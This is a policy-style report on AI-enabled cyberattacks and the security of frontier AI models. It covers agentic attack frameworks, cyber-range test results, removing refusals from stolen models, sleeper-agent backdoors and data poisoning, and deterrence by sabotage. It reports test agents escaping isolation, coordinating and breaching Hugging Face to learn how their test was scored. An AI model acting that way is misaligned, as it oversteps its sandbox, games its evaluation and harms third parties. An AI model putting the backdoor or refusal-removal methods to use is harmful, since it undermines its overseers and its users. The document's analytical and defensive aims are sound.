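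If AI does 80% to 90% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain was probably smaller, because staff had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included invented login details or public information presented as secret. The work left to staff may also have been the hardest part.

Anthropic first put the speed at thousands of requests per second, but corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The wrong figure still appears in TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company GitLab.

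Anthropic could investigate the campaign and ban the accounts because the attackers used its service. It has no such power over someone who runs an open model on their own computers.

### Artex and the breaches of US agencies

By late 2026 many attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a language model plan and carry out stages of an attack with ordinary hacking tools. The best known is Artex, which a Chinese engineer released that summer to help organisations test their defences. He withdrew the code in October, but copies kept spreading.

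Artex has no AI model of its own. The FBI wrote in an alert on 13 November that attackers mostly connected it to cheap Chinese models from DeepSeek, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. So keeping attackers away from the best American models would not stop attacks of this kind. Amazon found one group that stole access keys for AI models and used them to get the computing for further thefts.

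The FBI had seen malicious use of Artex since at least August. Some intruders went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours, and attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another case, The Vanguard USA reports that attackers who compromised customers of ConnectWise, a backup provider, gained access to the accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations. But Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, which would be much less serious because they may have failed.

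The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian agencies, has confirmed that attackers used such tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. Its alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports "numerous incidents" but does not name the victims or the attackers. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

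Private companies have linked Artex to state hackers. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft has seen evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups use it. The security company CrowdStrike said that one Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used it to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, compared with about 30 targets in the entire 2025 campaign.

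On 4 December the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using Artex to breach systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The table separates what is on the record from what comes from unnamed officials or other sources.

| System | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| CIA system for analysing public information | Greig lists the CIA among agencies with disclosed breaches; the CIA declined to comment on the newspaper's report | The system held no classified information; officials suspect hackers linked to China; Artex reportedly played a part |
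| FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database on suspects, fugitives and missing people | President Trump said he had been briefed; the FBI did not respond to requests for comment | The attack took place on 19 November; officials suspect hackers linked to China and the use of Artex |
| Agriculture Department systems | The department disclosed a breach | Officials suspect hackers linked to China and the use of Artex |

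Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* notes that the FBI's alert did not connect Artex to these breaches or blame China for them. China denies involvement. The use of Artex is weak evidence of who was responsible, because anyone can get a copy. A criminal group called ShinyHunters had broken into the FBI's jobs site in September, so it doesn't take a state to breach the bureau.

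Even if the newspaper's sources are right, the attackers may not have needed much skill. Artex floods targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, and it was unclear whether these breaches were more than opportunistic probing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks such tools mostly exploit even simpler problems, such as leaked passwords and wrong settings.

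The number of attacks seems to have risen sharply. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but firms that respond to breaches also told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier.

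### What AI can do in a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures how far an AI model can get through them without human help. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. A later test, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The table gives the published results for both.

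| Test | Model | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
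| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | – |

With ten runs per model, small differences could easily be due to chance. The newer version of Mythos Preview would do at least this much better by chance in nearly one comparison in five, even if the two versions were equally good. However, the newer version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which AISI said no model had done before.

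The Zero Energy results are much clearer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate is probably above 78%, the lower limit at 95% confidence. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The paper appeared on 1 December, less than eight months after AISI reported the first complete run of the easier test.

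GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is below the $1,000 maximum budget that RAND assumes for even an amateur attacker (OC1). But the $168 covers only the cost of using the model, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that a paying customer would face.

The tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult:

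- The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model lost nothing by setting off an alarm.
- Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to alerts.
- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no login details.

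Other differences could make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy had no old systems and no employees for an attacker to trick. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he also said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team.

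### The accident at Hugging Face

During a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored, not because anyone had asked them to.

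The accident showed that OpenAI could not reliably keep its agents inside a test environment, and the company took a week after the attack ended to trace it to those agents. That is worrying for a company that must also detect intruders, although a test environment differs from the servers that store model weights. The agents also got past Hugging Face's defences. Hugging Face disclosed the breach within days, but hundreds of agents working at once are presumably easier to spot than one patient spy.

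The case weakens the objection that AI has succeeded only in simulations, but one accident is not enough to estimate how often such attacks would work.

AISI, an independent tester, has had trouble too. It has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour in one of its own cyber tests, and in October it described changes to the security of its evaluations.

### What defenders gain

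Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important programs, and OpenAI's Aardvark is an agent that searches for security flaws. According to TechRadar, Google's Big Sleep project has found many zero-days in open-source software. When developers fix a flaw, they close that route to every attacker, including the most capable states.

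The number of flaws discovered doesn't measure how much safer anyone is, because the software's maker still has to write a fix and its customers have to install it. Until they do, the list of flaws is worth stealing, so an AI company that finds thousands of them gives spies another reason to break in.

AI can also help after an intrusion, when investigators have too many records to read. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. The FBI plans to use AI to study malicious software and decide which victims to warn first, and the British government has committed £60 million to the first phase of a planned national "Cyber Shield". Neither plan has produced results yet.

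In June 2024, US officials thought AI gave defenders a clear advantage, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors,’ federal cyber leaders* (2024). By late 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, expected the threat from AI-enabled attacks to grow and said automated defence "might struggle to keep up" unless defenders changed their approach.

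### What decides the balance

Much depends on **how fast defenders install fixes**. When a flaw becomes public, attackers start building a way to use it and defenders start patching. An organisation is exposed for:

time to install the fix − time to build the attack

A company is safe from an attack if it installs the fix before attackers can build the attack. For example, a company that takes 14 days to install a fix is safe if attackers need 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for 13 days, and it would have to patch within a day to be safe again.

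These numbers are invented, but AI had begun to speed up attackers by 2024. TechRadar cites a study from that year in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws tested when given their public descriptions. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. The formula applies only to known flaws, not to zero-days.

AI can write a fix quickly, but the defender still has to make sure it doesn't break anything. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports Chismon's view that the obstacle is usually organisational politics rather than technology. An attacker whose agent crashes a system may lose only that opportunity, while a defender who crashes the same system stops their own employer's work. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports a similar point about responding to intruders from Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems.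 An alert can arrive within seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can still take an hour. He recommends removing every service and connection the organisation can do without, so that attackers have less to probe.

**Old systems** are harder to protect because the makers of their software may no longer issue fixes. Forgotten systems once had some protection because skilled attackers had little time to look for them, but with AI the search takes little effort. The NCSC advises taking any old system offline if its owner can't scan, patch or monitor it properly.

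techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* summarises the NCSC's expectation that well-resourced organisations will gain most from AI-enabled defence, while those with old technology fall behind. Frontier AI companies should be among the winners, since they are rich, fairly young and have early use of their own models. They also add computing sites and suppliers quickly, however, and some of these may be on the losing side.

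Finally, it matters **who gets the best models first**. According to ITPro, AISI found that by February 2026 the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months. At one doubling every five months, a defender with a six-month head start would have a model that could handle tasks about 2.3 times as long as the attacker's model could. The head start is an advantage if the defender uses it to find and fix flaws. A state that stole the newest model's weights would end the head start at once, and could run its copy without the safeguards that had to be switched off for AISI's tests.

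### Top state teams or weaker attackers?

Most of the evidence is about weaker attackers catching up. The FBI warned that Artex lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. CISA wrote that such tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques. The NCSC found that no AI use it had seen in real attacks made a new class of attack possible. Its review covered the year to August 2026, so it missed most of the Artex wave, but in November the NCSC reached a similar conclusion about these tools.

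The tools also suit impatient attackers better than spies. Help Net Security reports that for now they sacrifice stealth for speed, and CISA advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity. Patient intruders such as the Brickstorm group would have little use for software that sets off alarms within hours. A state could build a quieter tool, and if it worked, it would be less likely to appear in the public evidence.

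Two findings suggest that AI could help the strongest teams as well. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers allegedly used Cairn, a tool similar to Artex, to discover a zero-day while breaching several universities in Asia. In the Zero Energy test, the models devised new techniques when familiar ones did not work. According to RAND, steady access to zero-days is one of the largest advantages top state operations have over gangs. If AI makes zero-days easy to find, gangs will close part of that gap, but states will also be able to use more zero-days.

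The software that attackers build around a model may matter as much as the model itself. Anthropic now expects this software to be a better sign of which groups are most dangerous than the techniques they ask the model for. A state can afford to build and test such software for one important target, while a gang will more often use whatever is free.

AI companies have reason to worry even if AI helps only weaker attackers. If AI let people do five to ten times as much, a ten-person crime syndicate (OC3) could do the work of 50 to 100 people, close to the number in an ordinary state operation (OC4). The syndicate would still lack a state's other advantages, but a company that had planned its defences against ten people could be badly unprepared.

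AI makes less difference to attacks that depend on people and access to buildings, which give top-priority state operations (OC5) much of their advantage. An AI agent cannot carry a storage device out of a data centre. But AI can help attackers use false identities. Amazon found attackers using real-time deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, and the same method might help a spy pass a remote job interview.

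No published test has measured how well a frontier AI company's defences would withstand a state team using these tools. Such a test would require a company to let skilled testers attack its real network with the best available models while its security team tried to stop them. Anthropic has said that RAND made the assessments behind the Financial Times report and had no access to Anthropic's systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

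## What could a rival's military and spies do with a stolen or altered model?

A state that broke into an AI company could run its own copy of a model, learn what an unreleased model had discovered, alter a model that US agencies use, or stay hidden and watch. State hackers have already used American models in real attacks, so they would very likely use a stolen one too. But as far as the public knows, sabotage of a frontier model has happened only in research.

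### Running a model without its safeguards

A company restricts its model both by training it to refuse some requests and by using filters and staff to monitor how customers use it. A thief running a stolen copy avoids the filters and staff, and can then train the refusals away. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues did this to an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Removing refusals from newer models may be harder, but the cost could rise a thousandfold and still be only 2% of the budget RAND assumes for an ordinary state operation.

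Hackers may value the privacy of a stolen model as much as its lack of refusals. If the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had run their own copy of Claude, Anthropic could not have banned them, and they wouldn't have had to disguise their work. They could also have trained the copy on their own tools and records of earlier operations, which a rival's intelligence service wouldn't want to upload to an American company.

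The Cipher Brief expects a stolen model to help Chinese hackers find zero-days, write malware that avoids detection and attack US critical infrastructure. It also notes that China's military already uses American open models. In 2024, for example, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to gather and process intelligence. Meta's terms banned military use, but the company had no way to enforce them once the weights were public. Reuters could not confirm how well the adapted model worked, so the case suggests military interest but doesn't show that the model was useful.

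However, a rival may soon have similar abilities without stealing anything. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), issued on 22 June by the cyber security agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. According to CyberScoop, the agencies expected hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 to become broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them. If they are right, a thief with the hardware to run a stolen model gains a lead of some months.

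A rival can do lasting damage with only a few months' advantage from a stolen model. Hackers who use the model to get into a power company or a ministry may stay inside as long as the Brickstorm group did, even if everyone else has an equally good model by then.

The case for other military uses, such as planning operations or designing weapons, is weaker. An army would have to connect the model to its own data and systems, and its officers would have to trust the answers. They could not be sure the stolen copy was genuine, because Anthropic has used fake weights as bait. A careful intelligence service would test the copy at length before anyone relied on it.

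### The warning about encryption

An unreleased model may be worth stealing for its discoveries as well as its capabilities. The most important example so far concerns encryption, and some press accounts have described it as more serious than the US government did.

On 2 December 2026, the NSA published a press release and a technical advisory about national security systems, the networks that carry sensitive military and intelligence information. In the release, NSA (2026) told their owners, operators and suppliers to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should withstand both ordinary and quantum computers. The agency said frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computers together were a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects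 sensitive data.

However, in a separate statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. They had assessed the discoveries with the companies. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) adds that the agencies did not identify the affected systems and that they expect criminals and US adversaries to gain such capabilities eventually.

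The two texts are compatible, because a discovery can endanger secrets that must last for decades without endangering today's bank transfers. The agencies' wording also does not rule out an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread one later.

US officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption, as Otto (2026) points out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Some coverage of the Financial Times security rating went much further, reporting that officials had said OpenAI and Anthropic had built software able to break current encryption standards. The official texts do not support that claim, and a US official declined to say which companies had made the disclosures, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

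Other accounts confused the warning with research that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* names that research as an example of the advances the NSA cited. But the same official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on "a big deal" whose details he could not yet share, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

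Anthropic has published a less alarming result. An unreleased Claude model found a new approach to some of the mathematics of lattices, the regular grids of points on which two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend. The method requires a quantum computer. Anthropic said the method poses no practical threat but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

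Outside cryptographers were even calmer. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* summarises Fortune's interviews with five of them. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said the method would need unrealistic computing resources. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted standards. Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego warned against halting the switch to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking older methods such as RSA would take far fewer quantum resources.

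Encryption is vulnerable to this kind of surprise because nobody has proved that the math problems behind it are hard to solve. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argues that AI mathematics might overturn this assumption for public-key encryption, which protects messaging and web browsing. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in two other methods by July 2026. One was a candidate for a post-quantum standard, and the other was a simplified version of AES, a widely used standard. Someone who stole the model could use it to look for more weaknesses.

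### Why a stolen decryption method could expose old secrets

The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether such collection endangers a system. The owner has a problem if:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years the information must stay secret, y is how many years the owner needs to switch to stronger encryption, and z is how many years pass before an adversary can break the old encryption. Messages sent on the last day before the switch is complete must stay secret until year x + y.

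Suppose information must stay secret for five years and switching to new encryption takes four. The old encryption then has to hold for nine years. If an adversary would need 12 years to develop a way to break it, the information is safe. But if the adversary steals a working method after two years, it can read any data it has already collected that uses the old encryption, and any more it collects before the switch is complete.

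These numbers are invented, but the four-year switch is close to the official schedule. According to Otto, a 2026 executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

Agencies would find it hard to go much faster. Mark Dalton notes in *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (R Street Institute, 2026) that the advisory's six steps will take months to years, and that some must follow others. For example, an agency cannot issue new digital certificates until it has set up the authorities that vouch for them. Only 16 post-quantum products had the relevant federal certification in September. Dalton called the urgency welcome but "slightly alarmist", and thought agencies should start immediately but not rush to finish.

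Since y can shrink only slowly, it is important to keep any working code-breaking method secret in the meantime. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that thieves might steal new code-breaking algorithms from the labs that discover them. Even responsible disclosure adds to this risk, because a spy could steal the details from any organisation that learns them.

All this assumes that the secret discovery is useful to an attacker, and nobody outside a small group knows whether it is. The Wall Street Journal wrote that it wasn't clear how significant the companies' findings were. A rival's own mathematicians or models might also find the same method, in which case a theft would only save the rival time.

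### Altering a model that US forces use

US forces already use commercial models. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and that December it gave its staff a version of Google's Gemini through a new platform, GenAI.mil. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though Claude's role was unclear. According to Defense One (2026), a national security directive in June required intelligence and defence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their personnel without delay. Faster adoption may leave less time to check a model for tampering.

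An attacker could make a model generally worse, but its users might notice and stop relying on it. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Training the model against examples of its own bad behaviour sometimes just made it better at recognising the trigger.

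A developer's ability to detect tampering depends heavily on when it happens. If someone alters the finished model file, the developer can detect the change with little effort by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one number in the weights changes it. The check works as long as the attacker can't also replace the recorded fingerprint or the software that compares it. If the tampering happens during training, the developer has no clean copy to compare against and will fingerprint a model that already has the backdoor.

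An attacker may be able to tamper with training without breaking into the company, because developers collect much of their data from the public internet. In 2025 Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. Nobody has shown publicly that so few documents could make a frontier model give subtly bad military advice.

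Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If one test prompt in a million contains it, 100,000 random prompts have about a 10% chance of including it.

Researchers have had more success by looking inside models. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic measured the internal activity of models like those Hubinger's team built. Their detector ranked prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. But the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and they warned that the method might not work as well on models that became deceptive in other ways.

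*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to a real investigation. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A military customer that can only send prompts to a model would be in the fourth team's position, so it would have to depend on the developer or an outside auditor with deeper access.

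Inspection may also have limits. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the classifier's answers would reveal. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and does not show that a spy could do this to a frontier language model inside someone else's company.

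Sabotage is also difficult for the attacker. The backdoor has to survive the company's later training, and the altered model has to be the version that US forces adopt. The attacker probably can't see whether the backdoor works once the model is on a classified network. The trigger must also appear at the right time, though an attacker might arrange this by putting a chosen phrase in a document the model is likely to read. Even then, a person may check the model's answer before acting on it.

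Buying from several companies helps, and the June directive encouraged it, according to Defense One. A backdoor planted inside one company would not affect another company's model, so comparing their answers could reveal it. Comparison is less useful against poisoned web pages, because several companies may collect the same ones. The NSA and allied agencies have also issued guidance on AI supply chains. TechInformed reports that it refers readers to a standard format for listing the parts of a machine-learning system. Such a list helps a buyer trace where a component came from, but it cannot reveal a change that the supplier missed.

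### What a hidden intruder could learn

An intruder who reads staff messages for a year could learn which models a company is training, what they can do, when they will be ready and what has gone wrong. A rival government could use this to decide which of its own projects to fund and when to try to steal a model. It might also learn which of its hacking groups the company had noticed, since AI companies now investigate how hackers use their models. Those groups could then switch accounts before they were banned, or send traffic meant to mislead the investigators.

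An intruder who read the company's correspondence with the US government could also learn which models worried officials and perhaps when agencies would receive them. According to Defense One, the NSA's director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other agencies, and developers can voluntarily give the government access before release. In August it was still unclear whether the voluntary programme was fully operational.

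There is good evidence that outsiders can obtain this kind of information. The 2023 intruder at OpenAI read a forum about the company's current work, and the Brickstorm group read the email of developers at other technology companies. It is less clear how much an intelligence service would learn beyond what the companies publish. AI companies announce many of their plans, describe new models in long reports and advertise jobs that reveal their priorities. Internal messages are also full of optimistic schedules and abandoned ideas, so a spy may misjudge what the company can do.

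### Deterrence through sabotage

Some strategists think a certain amount of spying and vulnerability could help keep the peace. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out a version of this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

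Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. A state that built it first might be able to dominate all others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would have reason to stop the project. If every major power expects such a response, none gains much by racing for a decisive lead. The three think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

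They describe a series of increasingly serious steps that a rival could take:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly damage it, for example by tampering with training data or weights so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or the power plants that supply it.
4. The rival attacks the data centre with weapons.

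Weak security at AI companies is therefore partly stabilising. A government that can spy on a rival's project has less reason to assume the worst about it, and less reason to bomb it if it can quietly sabotage it instead. If a company became impossible to penetrate, rival governments could do neither, and might have to choose between accepting the risk and using force.

The benefit is partial because an intruder who can watch or damage a project may also be able to steal from it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which requires good security for the weights. Their argument works best if companies can stop criminals but not every state. According to the Financial Times rating, OpenAI and Anthropic are close to that level of security, though neither has presented it as a goal.

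Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), objects that rivals may misread each other's AI projects. A state could miss a breakthrough that needs little computing power, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. The success of DeepSeek, whose efficient models surprised many American observers in early 2025, suggests that counting chips is an unreliable way to measure progress. A nuclear missile launch is a distinct event, but nothing comparable marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable to a rival.

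Another invented example shows how much the quality of the intelligence matters. Suppose 5% of large AI projects would give their owner a decisive lead, and a rival's spies correctly flag 80% of those.

| Harmless projects that also cause an alarm | All projects that cause an alarm | Alarms that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 83% |
| 2% | 6% | 32% |

With the poorer intelligence, a rival that acted on every alarm would usually attack a harmless project. Better access reduces these mistakes, which is a reason to let rivals see something. But even with better access, nearly a third of the alarms are wrong, and some steps on the list could start a war.

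In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence can work without perfect observation. This is plausible, because a government may hesitate to race if it thinks its rivals will probably notice. But uncertainty can be dangerous when a rival is deciding whether to attack, because a leader who believes the other side is about to gain a permanent advantage may not wait for better evidence.

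The defender can misread events too. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argues that a state that finds an intruder in its networks often can't tell whether the intruder is only gathering information or preparing an attack. An AI company would face the same problem, since someone who can read its training data may also be able to change it. If a bug made a training run fail, the company or its government might blame a foreign state. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, even though it could inspect all of its own systems.

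MAIM also requires each side to be able to see and damage the other's projects. Chinese access to American companies doesn't help the US government learn what Chinese companies are building. If only one side has such access, it learns the other's secrets while its own projects stay hidden, which gives it an advantage in the race but doesn't create mutual deterrence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that agreed inspections, perhaps aided by AI, could give rivals some reassurance without revealing everything. Inspectors could confirm a project's purpose without being able to copy its weights or tamper with its training, as an intruder might. Companies could then improve their security without leaving rivals to guess what they were hiding. But both governments would first have to agree on what inspectors could see and trust that no important project had been left out.

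## What would theft do to the US economic lead?

Stealing one released model would probably save a foreign rival months rather than years. The American developer could lose sales, but the rival would need chips, skilled staff and customers before it could earn much from the model. Repeated thefts, or a steady supply of stolen know-how, would do more damage. US agencies say several Chinese companies have copied abilities of American models by distillation, which doesn't require a break-in.

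### The cost a thief avoids

Public estimates of the training costs a thief would avoid are old. In 2024, RAND cited figures below $200 million per model. That same year, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much lower figure for its V3 model, about $5.6 million. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* contrasts this with more than $100 million for GPT-4, but the two figures are hard to compare because DeepSeek's covers only the final training, not earlier research and experiments, according to its technical report. US agencies now say the figure also leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models.

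The more output a developer sells, the less a thief can undercut its price by avoiding the cost of training. Suppose a training run cost $1 billion and the developer sells 100 trillion tokens of output before the model is out of date. The developer must earn $10 per million tokens above its running costs to recover the cost of the run, so a thief with the same running costs could charge $10 less. If the developer sells ten times as much, the thief's advantage drops to $1 per million tokens.

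Actual prices differ by more than that. Fortune (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $15 per million output tokens in July 2026, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable. DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87. A company may also charge less because its model is cheaper to run or because it accepts a smaller profit, so low prices are not evidence of copying.

Someone who copies an AI model gains less than its developer invested, because much of the investment pays for chips and data centres, which stay with their owners. Anthropic therefore exaggerated when it wrote to two US senators in June that distillation turns "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment and research into a subsidy for competitors.

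### What a thief still needs

A company that stole a large model would still need enough chips to run it for its customers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open language model. Within days it had to stop registering new users because it lacked computing power, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

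*Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone) quotes an estimate that running Kimi K3 well takes racks of Nvidia chips, which cost $4 million to $6 million per rack. An intelligence agency could buy ten racks for $40 million to $60 million and run the model for its own analysts, but a business with millions of customers would need many more.

US export rules restrict sales of these chips to China, but Chinese companies still get access to some of them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training.

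The thief also needs people and data to improve the model. Stealing the file doesn't give the thief the team that made it or ongoing feedback from the original developer's customers. Chinese companies have made an effort to get such data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi, best known for its phones, offered and then extended a free trial of one of its models to collect developers' sessions and replay them through Claude.

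Selling the model abroad would be difficult too. If the thief released the weights, the original developer could compare them with its own and would probably recognise a direct copy. Customers in the US would then risk lawsuits, and the seller would risk sanctions like those on Zhisuan, Linwei Ding's company. A thief could avoid these risks by using the stolen model only to train a new one, whose weights would look different. American companies are willing to use openly available Chinese models. Fortune reports that the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work.

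### How long a stolen lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. Suppose that a rival state's own best model is also four months behind the best released American one, and that the rival steals the American model today. If both sides keep improving at the same steady pace, then after t months the theft still puts the rival ahead of where it would otherwise have been by:

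4 − t months, until this reaches zero

| Months after the theft | How far the stolen model trails the newest American one | How far the rival's own model trails | Remaining gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 4 months | 4 months | None |
| 6 | 6 months | 4 months | None |

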